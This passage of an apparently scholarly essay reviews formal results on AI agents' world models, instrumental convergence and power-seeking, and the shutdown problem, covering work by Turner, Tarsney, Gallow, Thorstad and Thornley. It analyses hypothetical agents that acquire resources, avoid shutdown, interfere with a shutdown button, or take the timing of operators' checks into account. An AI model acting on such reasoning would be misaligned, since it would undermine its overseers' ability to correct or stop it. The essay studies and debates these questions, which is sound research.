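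An optimal policy for a single goal contains some information about the agent's world, but far too little to reconstruct it, even if the agent has a long horizon. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model of such a world has 1,900 independent probabilities.

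### Replies and extensions

Real agents often choose at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. The robot shows why a limit is necessary. If it picks a button by tossing a coin, it succeeds half of the time whatever the value of k. Since the best possible success rate is at most 100%, the robot's failure rate on these goals is never above one half, even though its choice of button reveals nothing about the door.

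*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) limits the agent's average failure rate across goals instead of its failure rate on every goal. The argument resembles the earlier ε/g bound on bad choices. When one side of a bet is much better than the other, an agent with low average regret can rarely choose the worse side. The average requirement is easier to check but guarantees less, because part of the error allowed by the new bound depends only on average regret and does not shrink as tasks get longer. With an average regret of 5%, the bound allows an average error of at least 0.05, even for an agent that handles extremely long tasks.

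Nayebi also finds limits on what knowledge competence requires. Good performance on these goals shows that an agent can predict what a treatment would do, but not that it can tell what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If the agent cannot see the whole state, it must remember whatever helps it predict later observations, but an observer may be unable to recover the hidden mechanism. No theorem of this type can show that an agent has learned a distinction its goals never test.

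In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the premise of uniform competence. They consider imperfect agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state, and prove that for any failure rate below 1, each such agent fails more often than that on some sufficiently long goal. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum goal length and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. But the theorem implies that even an unreliable agent must have an almost perfect model if its tasks are long enough, and the new result makes that implication hard to apply to real agents.

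Lu and colleagues instead give separate guarantees for individual transitions from one state to another. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but can be completely wrong about pages it never has to visit. Like landmarks, these transitions are points its plans depend on. For each one, their algorithm tests whether the agent's bets are consistent with the true probability. The tester must already know that probability, so the test can check what an agent knows but can't be used to learn from it. For transitions that haven't passed the test, a model can fit the agent's behaviour and still be wrong about the world.

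### From knowledge to behaviour

These theorems give overseers a reason not to rely on an agent's ignorance. If an agent does well on long and varied tasks whose success depends on when its operators check its work, overseers should assume its behaviour can take the timing of the checks into account. They can conclude this without knowing how the agent was trained or seeing inside it. They cannot assume that the agent knows about rare events, or about anything that makes little difference to its performance.

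Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting the world model from a capable agent and using it to check whether plans are safe. This would help most where the agent understands its environment better than its overseers do. But the number of bets needed grows with the square of the number of states. Recovering every probability in their 20-state environment with 50 trials for each would take about 100,000 bets, and real environments have far more states.

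A recovered model shows that the agent's policy contains certain information, but not how the agent uses it. A list of memorized answers to every possible bet would contain the same probabilities as a system that calculates each answer. Richens and colleagues therefore state that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), shows how much uncertainty can remain about what an agent will do, even when we know its goal and it always takes the best action according to its world model. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its current patients. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two world models fit everything the AI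 has done and seen so far, but they imply different treatments for the new patients.

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because only 40% of the current patients have healthy blood pressure without the second drug. The data do not show how the others would respond to each treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure. Observers who had seen the AI choose treatment B every time could not tell whether it would also choose B for the new patients.

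This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which assumes that the agent performs well after every change. Here the observers know only that it performs well under one set of conditions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if observers can rule out every dangerous decision. Weak predictability is easier to establish when the new conditions were already common in the data.

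Even complete knowledge of an agent's world model would not be enough to determine its goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility that depends on the same variables. A medical AI that knows which drugs are dangerous together could use that knowledge to protect patients or to harm them.

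## Resource acquisition when the goal is unknown

Some means are useful for very different goals. Money, for example, helps people who want to feed the hungry, take revenge on a rival or collect stamps, so we can expect most people to want some even if we don't know what they would spend it on. Omohundro (2008) applied this idea to AI in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them.

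Omohundro's opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a chess-playing robot. He warned that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will break into other machines, copy itself and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours. More computing power helps the robot win, so the goal of winning gives it a reason to acquire more.

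In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He described three ways to predict a superintelligence's behavior even if this is true. We might know what goal its designers successfully gave it, or know that it began as a copy of a human mind. If we know neither, we can look for things that would help it succeed across a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that such things exist and that many intelligent agents will therefore be likely to pursue them.

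Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but many do it because staying out of trouble serves most of their goals. He expects predictions based on what serves most goals to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them. But a predictor can't use the instrumental convergence thesis without knowing how to count "a wide range of goals" and what probability "likely" stands for.

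### Counting the goals that favour an action

Turner and colleagues define these terms precisely and illustrate them with a small example. An agent stands at a fork and can go left, go right or shut down permanently. On each side, an entrance leads to an upper and a lower room, and the agent can never return to the fork. On the right, it can stay in either room forever. On the left, it can stay only in the lower room and must return there after each visit to the upper one.

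They call an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals its POWER. To calculate it for a state s, we take the best possible value from s, subtract the reward for being in s already, and average the result over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction is there because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step.

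Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward forever, which is 0.5 on average. An agent in the lower right room can choose the better of two rooms, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. An agent in the lower left room gets an average reward between these two, because it can collect the reward of a good upper room only every other step.

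| Position | POWER if γ = 0.1 | POWER if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left room | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Lower right room | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These figures depend on the choice of reward functions. If the agent's only reward came from being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare versions of a reward function that assign the same rewards to different states. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many versions favour right over left as left over right.

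The proof pairs each version in which going left is best with its own partner, in which going right is best. The partner has the same rewards, except that those of the left entrance and rooms are swapped with those of their counterparts on the right. Going right is best in the partner because the agent can copy on the right whatever it would have done on the left. Going right can also be best in versions that have no such partner, because the agent can stay in the upper right room but not in the upper left one.

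If two of the eight states (the fork, shutdown, two entrances and four rooms) have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the reward function has 28 versions. With γ = 0.9, going right is the only best move in 10 of them and going left in 8. The two are equally good in 3, and shutting down is best in the other 7. If only one state has a reward, going left and going right are each the only best move in three versions. "Most" can therefore mean a modest lead or even a tie, and it does not mean that the agent will probably go right.

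Keeping options open tends to be optimal. This result applies at any discount factor when the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, and when the agent can reach each set of options only by taking the corresponding action. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because an intact vase leaves the robot every option that a broken one would, and the robot can still break it later.

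### Where agents end up and how they get there

Few environments match this pattern exactly, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. Such an agent eventually settles into a cycle, which can be staying in one place or going around a loop. If one set of cycles contains a copy of another set, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. For a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms, any two rooms together contain a copy of the third, so most reward functions favour ending up in one of those two rather than in the third.

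Turner and colleagues stress that this theorem concerns where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take. A robot will tend not to stand forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may well cross it. Predicting an action requires a fork where each branch leads to different final patterns and the agent cannot turn back. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common wherever actions are irreversible.

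POWER changes little when an agent takes an action it can quickly reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For example, if an agent can deposit or withdraw its savings in one step, it has almost the same POWER whether the money is in the bank or in its pocket.

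An action that leads to more POWER can still be optimal less often than one that leads to less. In a counterexample by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3.

The same four numbers arise in a simple building. Suppose rewards come only from three final rooms, A, B and C, and the agent is extremely patient. The north door leads to all three rooms. The north-east door leads only to A and B, but reaches them one step sooner. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so north gives more POWER. But the agent goes north only if C is the best room, which happens a third of the time. The other two thirds of the time, it goes north-east because that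 route to the best room is shorter.

North has the higher average because it is much better when C is the best room and only slightly worse otherwise. When C is best, it beats the next best room by 1/4 on average, whereas the detour delays the agent by only one step. If the tolerance is larger than the loss from that delay, a near-optimal agent may go north whatever its goal is. A predictor who relied on the count of optimal policies would expect north-east twice as often as north, and could be badly wrong about such an agent.

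The definition of POWER also assumes that the agent will find the best policy for every goal. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent chooses between two halls. The left hall has two exits that are easy to find. The right hall has one easy exit and two more that each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With random rewards at the exits, the left hall has a POWER of 2/3 and the right hall 3/4. But the right hall is worth only 1/2 to an agent that has not found the hidden exits, so that agent would do better in the left hall. A predictor therefore needs to know which options the agent can actually use.

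These theorems are about options, not resources such as money, energy or computers. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. The step from options to resources is plausible because resources often provide options, but acquiring resources can also use up options. For example, someone who spends ten years building a factory gives up everything else they could have done in that time.

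### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about goals than Turner and colleagues, whose agents add up rewards over time. Tarsney's agents can have any preferences about final outcomes. Each possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes expected utility. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome, and an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

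Tarsney represents ignorance about the goal by assigning utilities to outcomes at random. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. The agent then chooses between two options, one of which ranks higher by some measure of power. The measure is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

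In the simplest case, one option offers every lottery that the other offers, plus at least one more. This kind of power is strictly convergent. The agent cannot do worse with the larger set, because everything in the smaller set is still available. It sometimes does better because a flat boundary can separate the smaller set, which includes all mixtures of its own lotteries, from any lottery that only the larger set offers. Some utility function increases across this boundary toward the new lottery, and an agent with that function prefers the new lottery to everything in the smaller set. So do agents with slightly different utilities, and together these agents have a probability above zero.

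If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, this kind of power is absolutely convergent. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent's current computers let it give any one of them a probability of 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. More computers would let it raise that to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The agent could then improve on the lottery it previously liked best by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that is not indifferent among the three outcomes therefore prefers to have the extra computers.

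Tarsney points out that such agents will also give up something or run some risk to get more power. How much they will give up or risk depends on the goal. If an agent values one of the three outcomes at 1 and the others at 0, the extra computers raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept up to a one-in-six risk of ending up with nothing. If it values two outcomes at 1, its expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and it would accept at most a one-in-sixteen risk.

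The idea covers several of the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Free information can't reduce what an agent is able to do, because the agent can always ignore it. Survival usually keeps more lotteries available than destruction does. Resources count as power in the strongest sense if they help with every possible goal, but Tarsney concedes that this takes considerable idealization. He adds that real options will rarely, if ever, rank this neatly, because almost every choice means giving something up.

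A broader measure does not depend on which particular outcomes an agent can affect. We relabel the outcomes of one option and check whether the other option includes all the relabeled outcomes, as in Turner and colleagues' left-right example.

| What the more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, plus more | More than half the time |
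| Lotteries that extend beyond the other option's in every direction | Always |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery the other option offers, plus more | At least half the time |
| Lotteries that extend beyond such a relabelled copy in every direction | More than half the time |

An option can score higher on the third of these measures without being more likely to be chosen, as an example of Tarsney's shows. One option gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option offers more lotteries, but both shift probability from X to Y, so an agent chooses it only if it prefers Y to X, which is true half of the time.

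### Why no complete ranking can predict every choice

For many pairs of options, none of these measures gives a ranking. Tarsney proves that no single score for power applies to every option and always predicts which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. It can eliminate one outcome of its choice, which leaves each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9, or it can favour one outcome of its choice, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the other nine 1/12. The table shows the expected utility for two kinds of agent, where an outcome has a utility of 1 if the agent is content with it and 0 otherwise.

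| Agent | Eliminates one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten outcomes | 1 | 0.917 |
| Content with only one outcome | 0.111 | 0.25 |

In a population where almost every agent is content with nine of the ten outcomes, and which nine varies at random between agents, nearly all agents choose elimination. In a population where almost every agent is content with just one outcome, nearly all choose to favour their one outcome. Both populations treat the ten outcomes alike, and including a tiny share of agents with every other kind of goal satisfies Tarsney's remaining condition. A score that ranks elimination higher is wrong for the second population, one that ranks it lower is wrong for the first, and one that ranks the options equally is wrong for both.

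Agents that are easy to please want protection against a few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please want the ability to bring about a few good ones. A predictor may therefore need to know how demanding an agent is, even without knowing what it wants.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

This problem disappears when power is absolute or nearly so. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which no option can improve on, whatever the agent's goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and an agent can give its favourite outcome, worth 1, a probability of 99%, its expected utility is at least 0.99, so no other option can be more than 0.01 better.

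The attraction of near-absolute power still depends on what the agent would otherwise get. Suppose the alternative is the option above of favouring one outcome. For the agent that is content with only one outcome, near-absolute power would raise expected utility from 0.25 to 0.99, so it would accept up to a 75% risk of getting an outcome worth nothing. The agent that is content with nine outcomes already gets 0.917 and would accept a risk of only about 7%. If it could instead eliminate the outcome it dislikes, its expected utility would already be 1 and it would have no reason to take any risk.

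Tarsney thinks that convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than that of agents in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people today fall far short of absolute power, and pursuing more power is risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is useful for many goals may therefore not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

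One agent can have power without reducing another's. In another of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers are ordering a pizza. They are so deferential that if any one of them asked for different toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has taken power from anyone. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way. So to predict that an AI system would disempower people, we need to know something about what both the system and the people want.

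### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also asks how an agent with random desires would behave, and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. Gallow gives each possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. In a one-off choice between any two actions, each is then equally likely to be the better one for the agent.

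Gallow finds three biases when there are three or more actions or a series of choices. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each lead to a known result, and a third is equally likely to lead to either of two other results. The third action's expected utility is an average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single random number. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, each action with a known result is best about 35% of the time, and the uncertain one about 30%.

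Another bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes, but would always choose the first if it changed its desires now. Keeping its desires gets it the better of two random results instead of a single random result, which is an improvement two times in three if the results are equally variable. Bostrom predicted this bias but listed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

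The remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it will pass up the first prize.

Gallow warns that a bias towards options that lead to more choices is not a bias towards survival or resources. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the idea that a superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

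The best reply to Gallow is that his even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas a forecast about resources concerns the first step that many plans share. Suppose an agent can pick one of two results now, or gather resources first and then pick one of twenty others. In any pair of results, each is equally likely to be the better one. But 20 of the 22 results require resources, so the best one requires them 91% of the time, and the agent gathers them just as often. The five-prize example works the same way.

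When a reader raised a similar objection to the draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow answered that two biases oppose each other in such cases. More plans may begin with gathering resources, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias was stronger. We can calculate which is stronger in the example if desires follow a normal distribution. Suppose each of the twenty later plans could lead to any of several equally likely results, all different, while the two immediate results remain certain.

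| Possible results of each later plan | Chance that the agent gathers resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 52% |

Uncertainty can therefore cancel almost all of the advantage of having ten times as many plans. But these figures unrealistically assume that the agent values each result independently of the others. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with similar numbers of paperclips almost equally. If the ten possible results of a plan are much the same to the agent, the uncertainty hardly matters, and the chance rises back towards 91%. But if the twenty plans are also much the same, having so many of them hardly helps. The predictor needs to know which differences between results the agent cares about, and it can't learn this by assuming that the agent's desires are random.

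### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, stronger claim is that many agents would be likely to pursue those things. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe requires the third and much stronger claim that many agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

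Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow would likewise find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

A simple condition shows the gap between the first two claims. Let N be an agent's chance of achieving its goal if it makes no attempt to gain extra resources, S its chance if an attempt works, and F its chance if an attempt fails. If q is the probability that an attempt works, and the agent cares only about this goal, trying is worthwhile when

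qS + (1 − q)F > N

The resources are useful whenever S is greater than N, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose that S is 99%, that an attempt to get the resources works 90% of the time, and that people shut the agent down if the attempt fails, so F is zero. Trying then gives the agent an 89% chance of achieving its goal. The resources would be useful both to an agent that would otherwise succeed 95% of the time and to one that would otherwise succeed 10% of the time, but only the second should try to get them.

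Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as effort or guilt, but q depends on ability. If greater ability raised q to 97%, trying would give a 96% chance of success, and even the first agent would gain about one percentage point. A near-optimal agent with a tolerance of two points might still not try. The second agent would gain 86 points, so if these were its only options, it would make some attempt at any tolerance below that.

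This supports the forecast for agents whose goals are very hard to achieve or have no natural limit. Gallow quotes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of π has a reason, in many situations, to acquire unlimited physical resources, because there are always more digits to calculate. But if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources may just delay the milk.

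Clark replies to Gallow with an argument that does not involve random goals. If people might cancel an agent's goal before the agent has achieved it, the agent's expected degree of success is lower. Clark concludes that anything that makes people less likely to intervene is valuable to the agent, other things being equal. The argument assumes that the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who could intervene, and that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Under those assumptions it seems sound, but it shows only that reducing the chance of intervention would be useful to the agent, not that the agent would try to do so. Clark concedes that an argument does not yield a prediction if it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size.

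Thorstad's most restrictive claim raises the question of what else the agent values. In the condition above, the agent that would otherwise succeed 10% of the time gains 79 points by trying when q is 90%. If it also counted the harm to people as a loss of 80 points, it would not try. We cannot use convergence arguments to determine whether an agent cares about such harm, because they assume that we know nothing about its goals. Tarsney notes that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power, in which case no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that power could still be strictly convergent if, as far as we know, agents are just as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it.

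Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any real agent by counting reassigned rewards. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Listing more crimes he might commit would increase the number of swaps that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. In his view, a superintelligence with even imperfect training and a capacity for moral learning would not be likely to have harmful values just because many harmful values are possible.

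This is a strong objection to treating the share of reward functions as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly accept it, as their footnote about "most" shows, but add that reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. If most of the alternatives to a well-chosen goal favour gathering resources, small errors in choosing it could matter a great deal. Counting possible goals cannot show how often such errors happen, because that depends on how developers train their systems.

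Tarsney replies that precise probabilities may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough. That is a good reason to take precautions, but at 50% a predictor can only guess whether the agent will seek power.

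## Avoiding shutdown and other permanent failure states

Permanently shutting an agent down removes all its remaining options, so counting options should give the clearest predictions about shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply their method to shutdown in Corollary 6.14, which covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. If such an agent can reach at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any given one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. "Most" here has the earlier sense of counting reassigned rewards.

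The proof swaps the chosen state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay, much as in the earlier fork example. The agent may still pass through a state it can leave, but once it enters a terminal state it stays there. If shutdown is terminal, then under most reward functions the agent does best by never shutting down. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

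One example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In the example's starting position, going left kills the player, and the game then stays forever on a screen showing the final position. Every other direction keeps thousands of other endings within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, a player who maximizes average reward does not go left. The argument does not depend on the game's usual score.

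This prediction is narrower than saying that the player will try to stay alive. Each game-over screen shows the final position, so dying elsewhere in the maze counts as a different ending. The player tends to avoid this particular death, but the options this keeps open include other deaths.

The corollary also doesn't cover pauses. If operators switch a robot off every night and on again every morning, "off" is not a terminal state. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward loses nothing from a single pause, however long, if someone will restart it, though an agent with a deadline might lose a great deal.

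### When the agent is only nearly optimal

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. An illustration that is not from their paper shows how much this matters. An agent can settle in any of n end states, one of which is shutdown. Each end state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, which the agent receives at every step once it settles there. Shutdown is the best end state for 1/n of goals.

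Now suppose the agent accepts any end state within ε of the best. If shutdown has a reward of x, the other n − 1 rewards must all be below x + ε. This has a probability of (x + ε)ⁿ⁻¹ when x is less than 1 − ε, and it is certain otherwise. Averaging over x, shutdown is acceptable for a share of goals equal to

(1 − εⁿ)/n + ε

| End states | Shutdown is best | Shutdown is within 0.01 of the best | Shutdown is within 0.1 of the best |
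|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

Under exact optimality, adding end states can make the share of reward functions for which shutdown is optimal as small as we like. With a tolerance of 0.1, shutdown remains acceptable for at least 10% of reward functions, however many end states we add. This is because the best available reward cannot exceed 1, so shutdown is always within the tolerance when its own reward is above 0.9.

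For an agent with 100 end states and a tolerance of 0.1, near-optimality alone can't rule out shutdown for 11% of goals. The agent wouldn't necessarily shut down for all of these goals. On average, 11 of the 100 end states are acceptable, and if the agent were equally likely to settle in any acceptable one, it would choose shutdown only 1% of the time across all goals. But a slight habit of complying with people, learned in training, could be enough to make it shut down for the full 11%.

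The same formula gives the bonus that designers would need to add to the reward for shutdown. With a bonus of 0.1, an exactly optimal agent with 100 end states shuts down for 11% of goals. To raise that to 90%, designers would need a bonus of about 0.89, which is most of the reward range.

The 10% floor depends on the uniform distribution, where no option can be much better than the other good ones. If rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with the same average of 0.5, a few options are far better than the rest. Shutdown is then within 0.1 of the best of 100 end states for only about 1.2% of goals. Having many options therefore improves the forecast's reliability much more if some of them may be outstanding.

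### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. At Turner and colleagues' fork, the agent could go left, go right or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, and each is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. A large enough network contains a copy of everything on the left and of everything on the right. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

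Thorstad sees two possible replies, neither of which helps the argument for danger. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the threat by offering them one. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states isn't what matters, and we learn little from a model representing shutdown as a single state.

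The share of goals for which Dreamland is best depends heavily on which of these replies one accepts. Suppose an agent has ten end states in which it stays active, plus a Dreamland of 1,000 states. If all 1,010 rewards are independent, a dream state is best for 99% of goals. If the dream states all have the same reward, Dreamland is best for one goal in eleven, or 9%. If their rewards share a common value apart from differences of at most 0.01, the formula above gives about 10%.

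For goals that concern the outside world, the dream states should count as roughly one, because differences between dreams don't change, for example, how many stamps a stamp collector has. A defender of the forecast can therefore count only the differences that affect how well the goal is met and that the agent can choose between. An active agent can affect how many stamps there are. After a shutdown, the world may still go on in many different ways, but the agent can no longer choose among them.

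I think this restores the forecast for many goals, but it requires an assumption about goals that the original count was not supposed to need.

It does not cover an agent that mainly values its own internal processes, or one that expects people to look after its goal once the agent is gone.

### Reassigned rewards and real agents

Thorstad's earlier doubt about reassigned rewards applies however we count the states. He imagines an agent at the same fork whose rewards are 3 for being shut down, 2 for each of two other states, 1 for each of another two, and 0 for the rest. There are 1,680 ways to assign these eight numbers to the eight states. For a very patient agent, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or 19%. But the agent would shut down under its actual values, and the count does not measure how easily training could have produced the other assignments.

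Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. These functions can assign any reward to unvisited states. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states, some of which it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent can keep returning to. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these states gives a function that fits the training just as well but favours staying active. The number of possible swaps grows with the number of states the agent can keep returning to.

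In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the argument treats all these functions as equally likely. Thorstad argues that current AI systems, like people, apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, because they have already learned not to steal.

This is a strong objection to treating unvisited states as blank, but it doesn't settle which lesson an agent will carry over. An agent rewarded mainly for finishing tasks may have learned to treat interruptions as obstacles, and only experiments can show whether it has.

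### What follows from caring about the button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from assumptions about how an agent chooses, rather than from a count of goals. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why such an agent is hard to design.

In the setting for the First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed or try to cause it to be pressed. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. Suppose this probability is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause it. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, trying to prevent the press is worth 9.4 and trying to cause it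 is worth 4.6. If the two values are swapped, trying to cause the press becomes the best option, worth 9.4. According to the theorem, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably act on any preference between staying on and shutting down, however slight.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley's view of an agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | A preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available | Shows some promise, but known designs still have flaws |
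| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its choice at the next step and takes it into account | Could not think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about what follows from an attempt, not about the attempt itself | Might leave the button alone, but we could not be sure |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | Hard to see how this would help |
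| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better Chances | An agent that prefers X to Y prefers a higher probability of X | Could not act sensibly under uncertainty |

The theorem is about agents that never choose an option they like less. In the example, leaving the button alone has a loss of 2.4, so an agent with a tolerance of 3 might not touch it. In general, the loss is the change in the probability of a press multiplied by the difference in value between staying on and shutting down. We can only expect a near-optimal agent to interfere when this product, minus the value the agent gives up by interfering, is greater than its tolerance.

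The theorem also implies that an agent that expects the rest of its run to go badly by its own standards will try to get someone to press the shutdown button, perhaps by misbehaving. Thornley doubts that such an agent would be of much use. Thorstad does not require agents to avoid causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe ought to encourage it. If a predictor doesn't know the agent's goal, Thornley's conditions support only the forecast that an agent with a preference about the button will interfere with it, either to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

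### Why indifference is fragile

An agent with no preference about the shutdown button would have no reason to interfere with it. The Second Theorem shows why this is rare. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. If the agent regards a short run and a long run as equal, any improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer that one.

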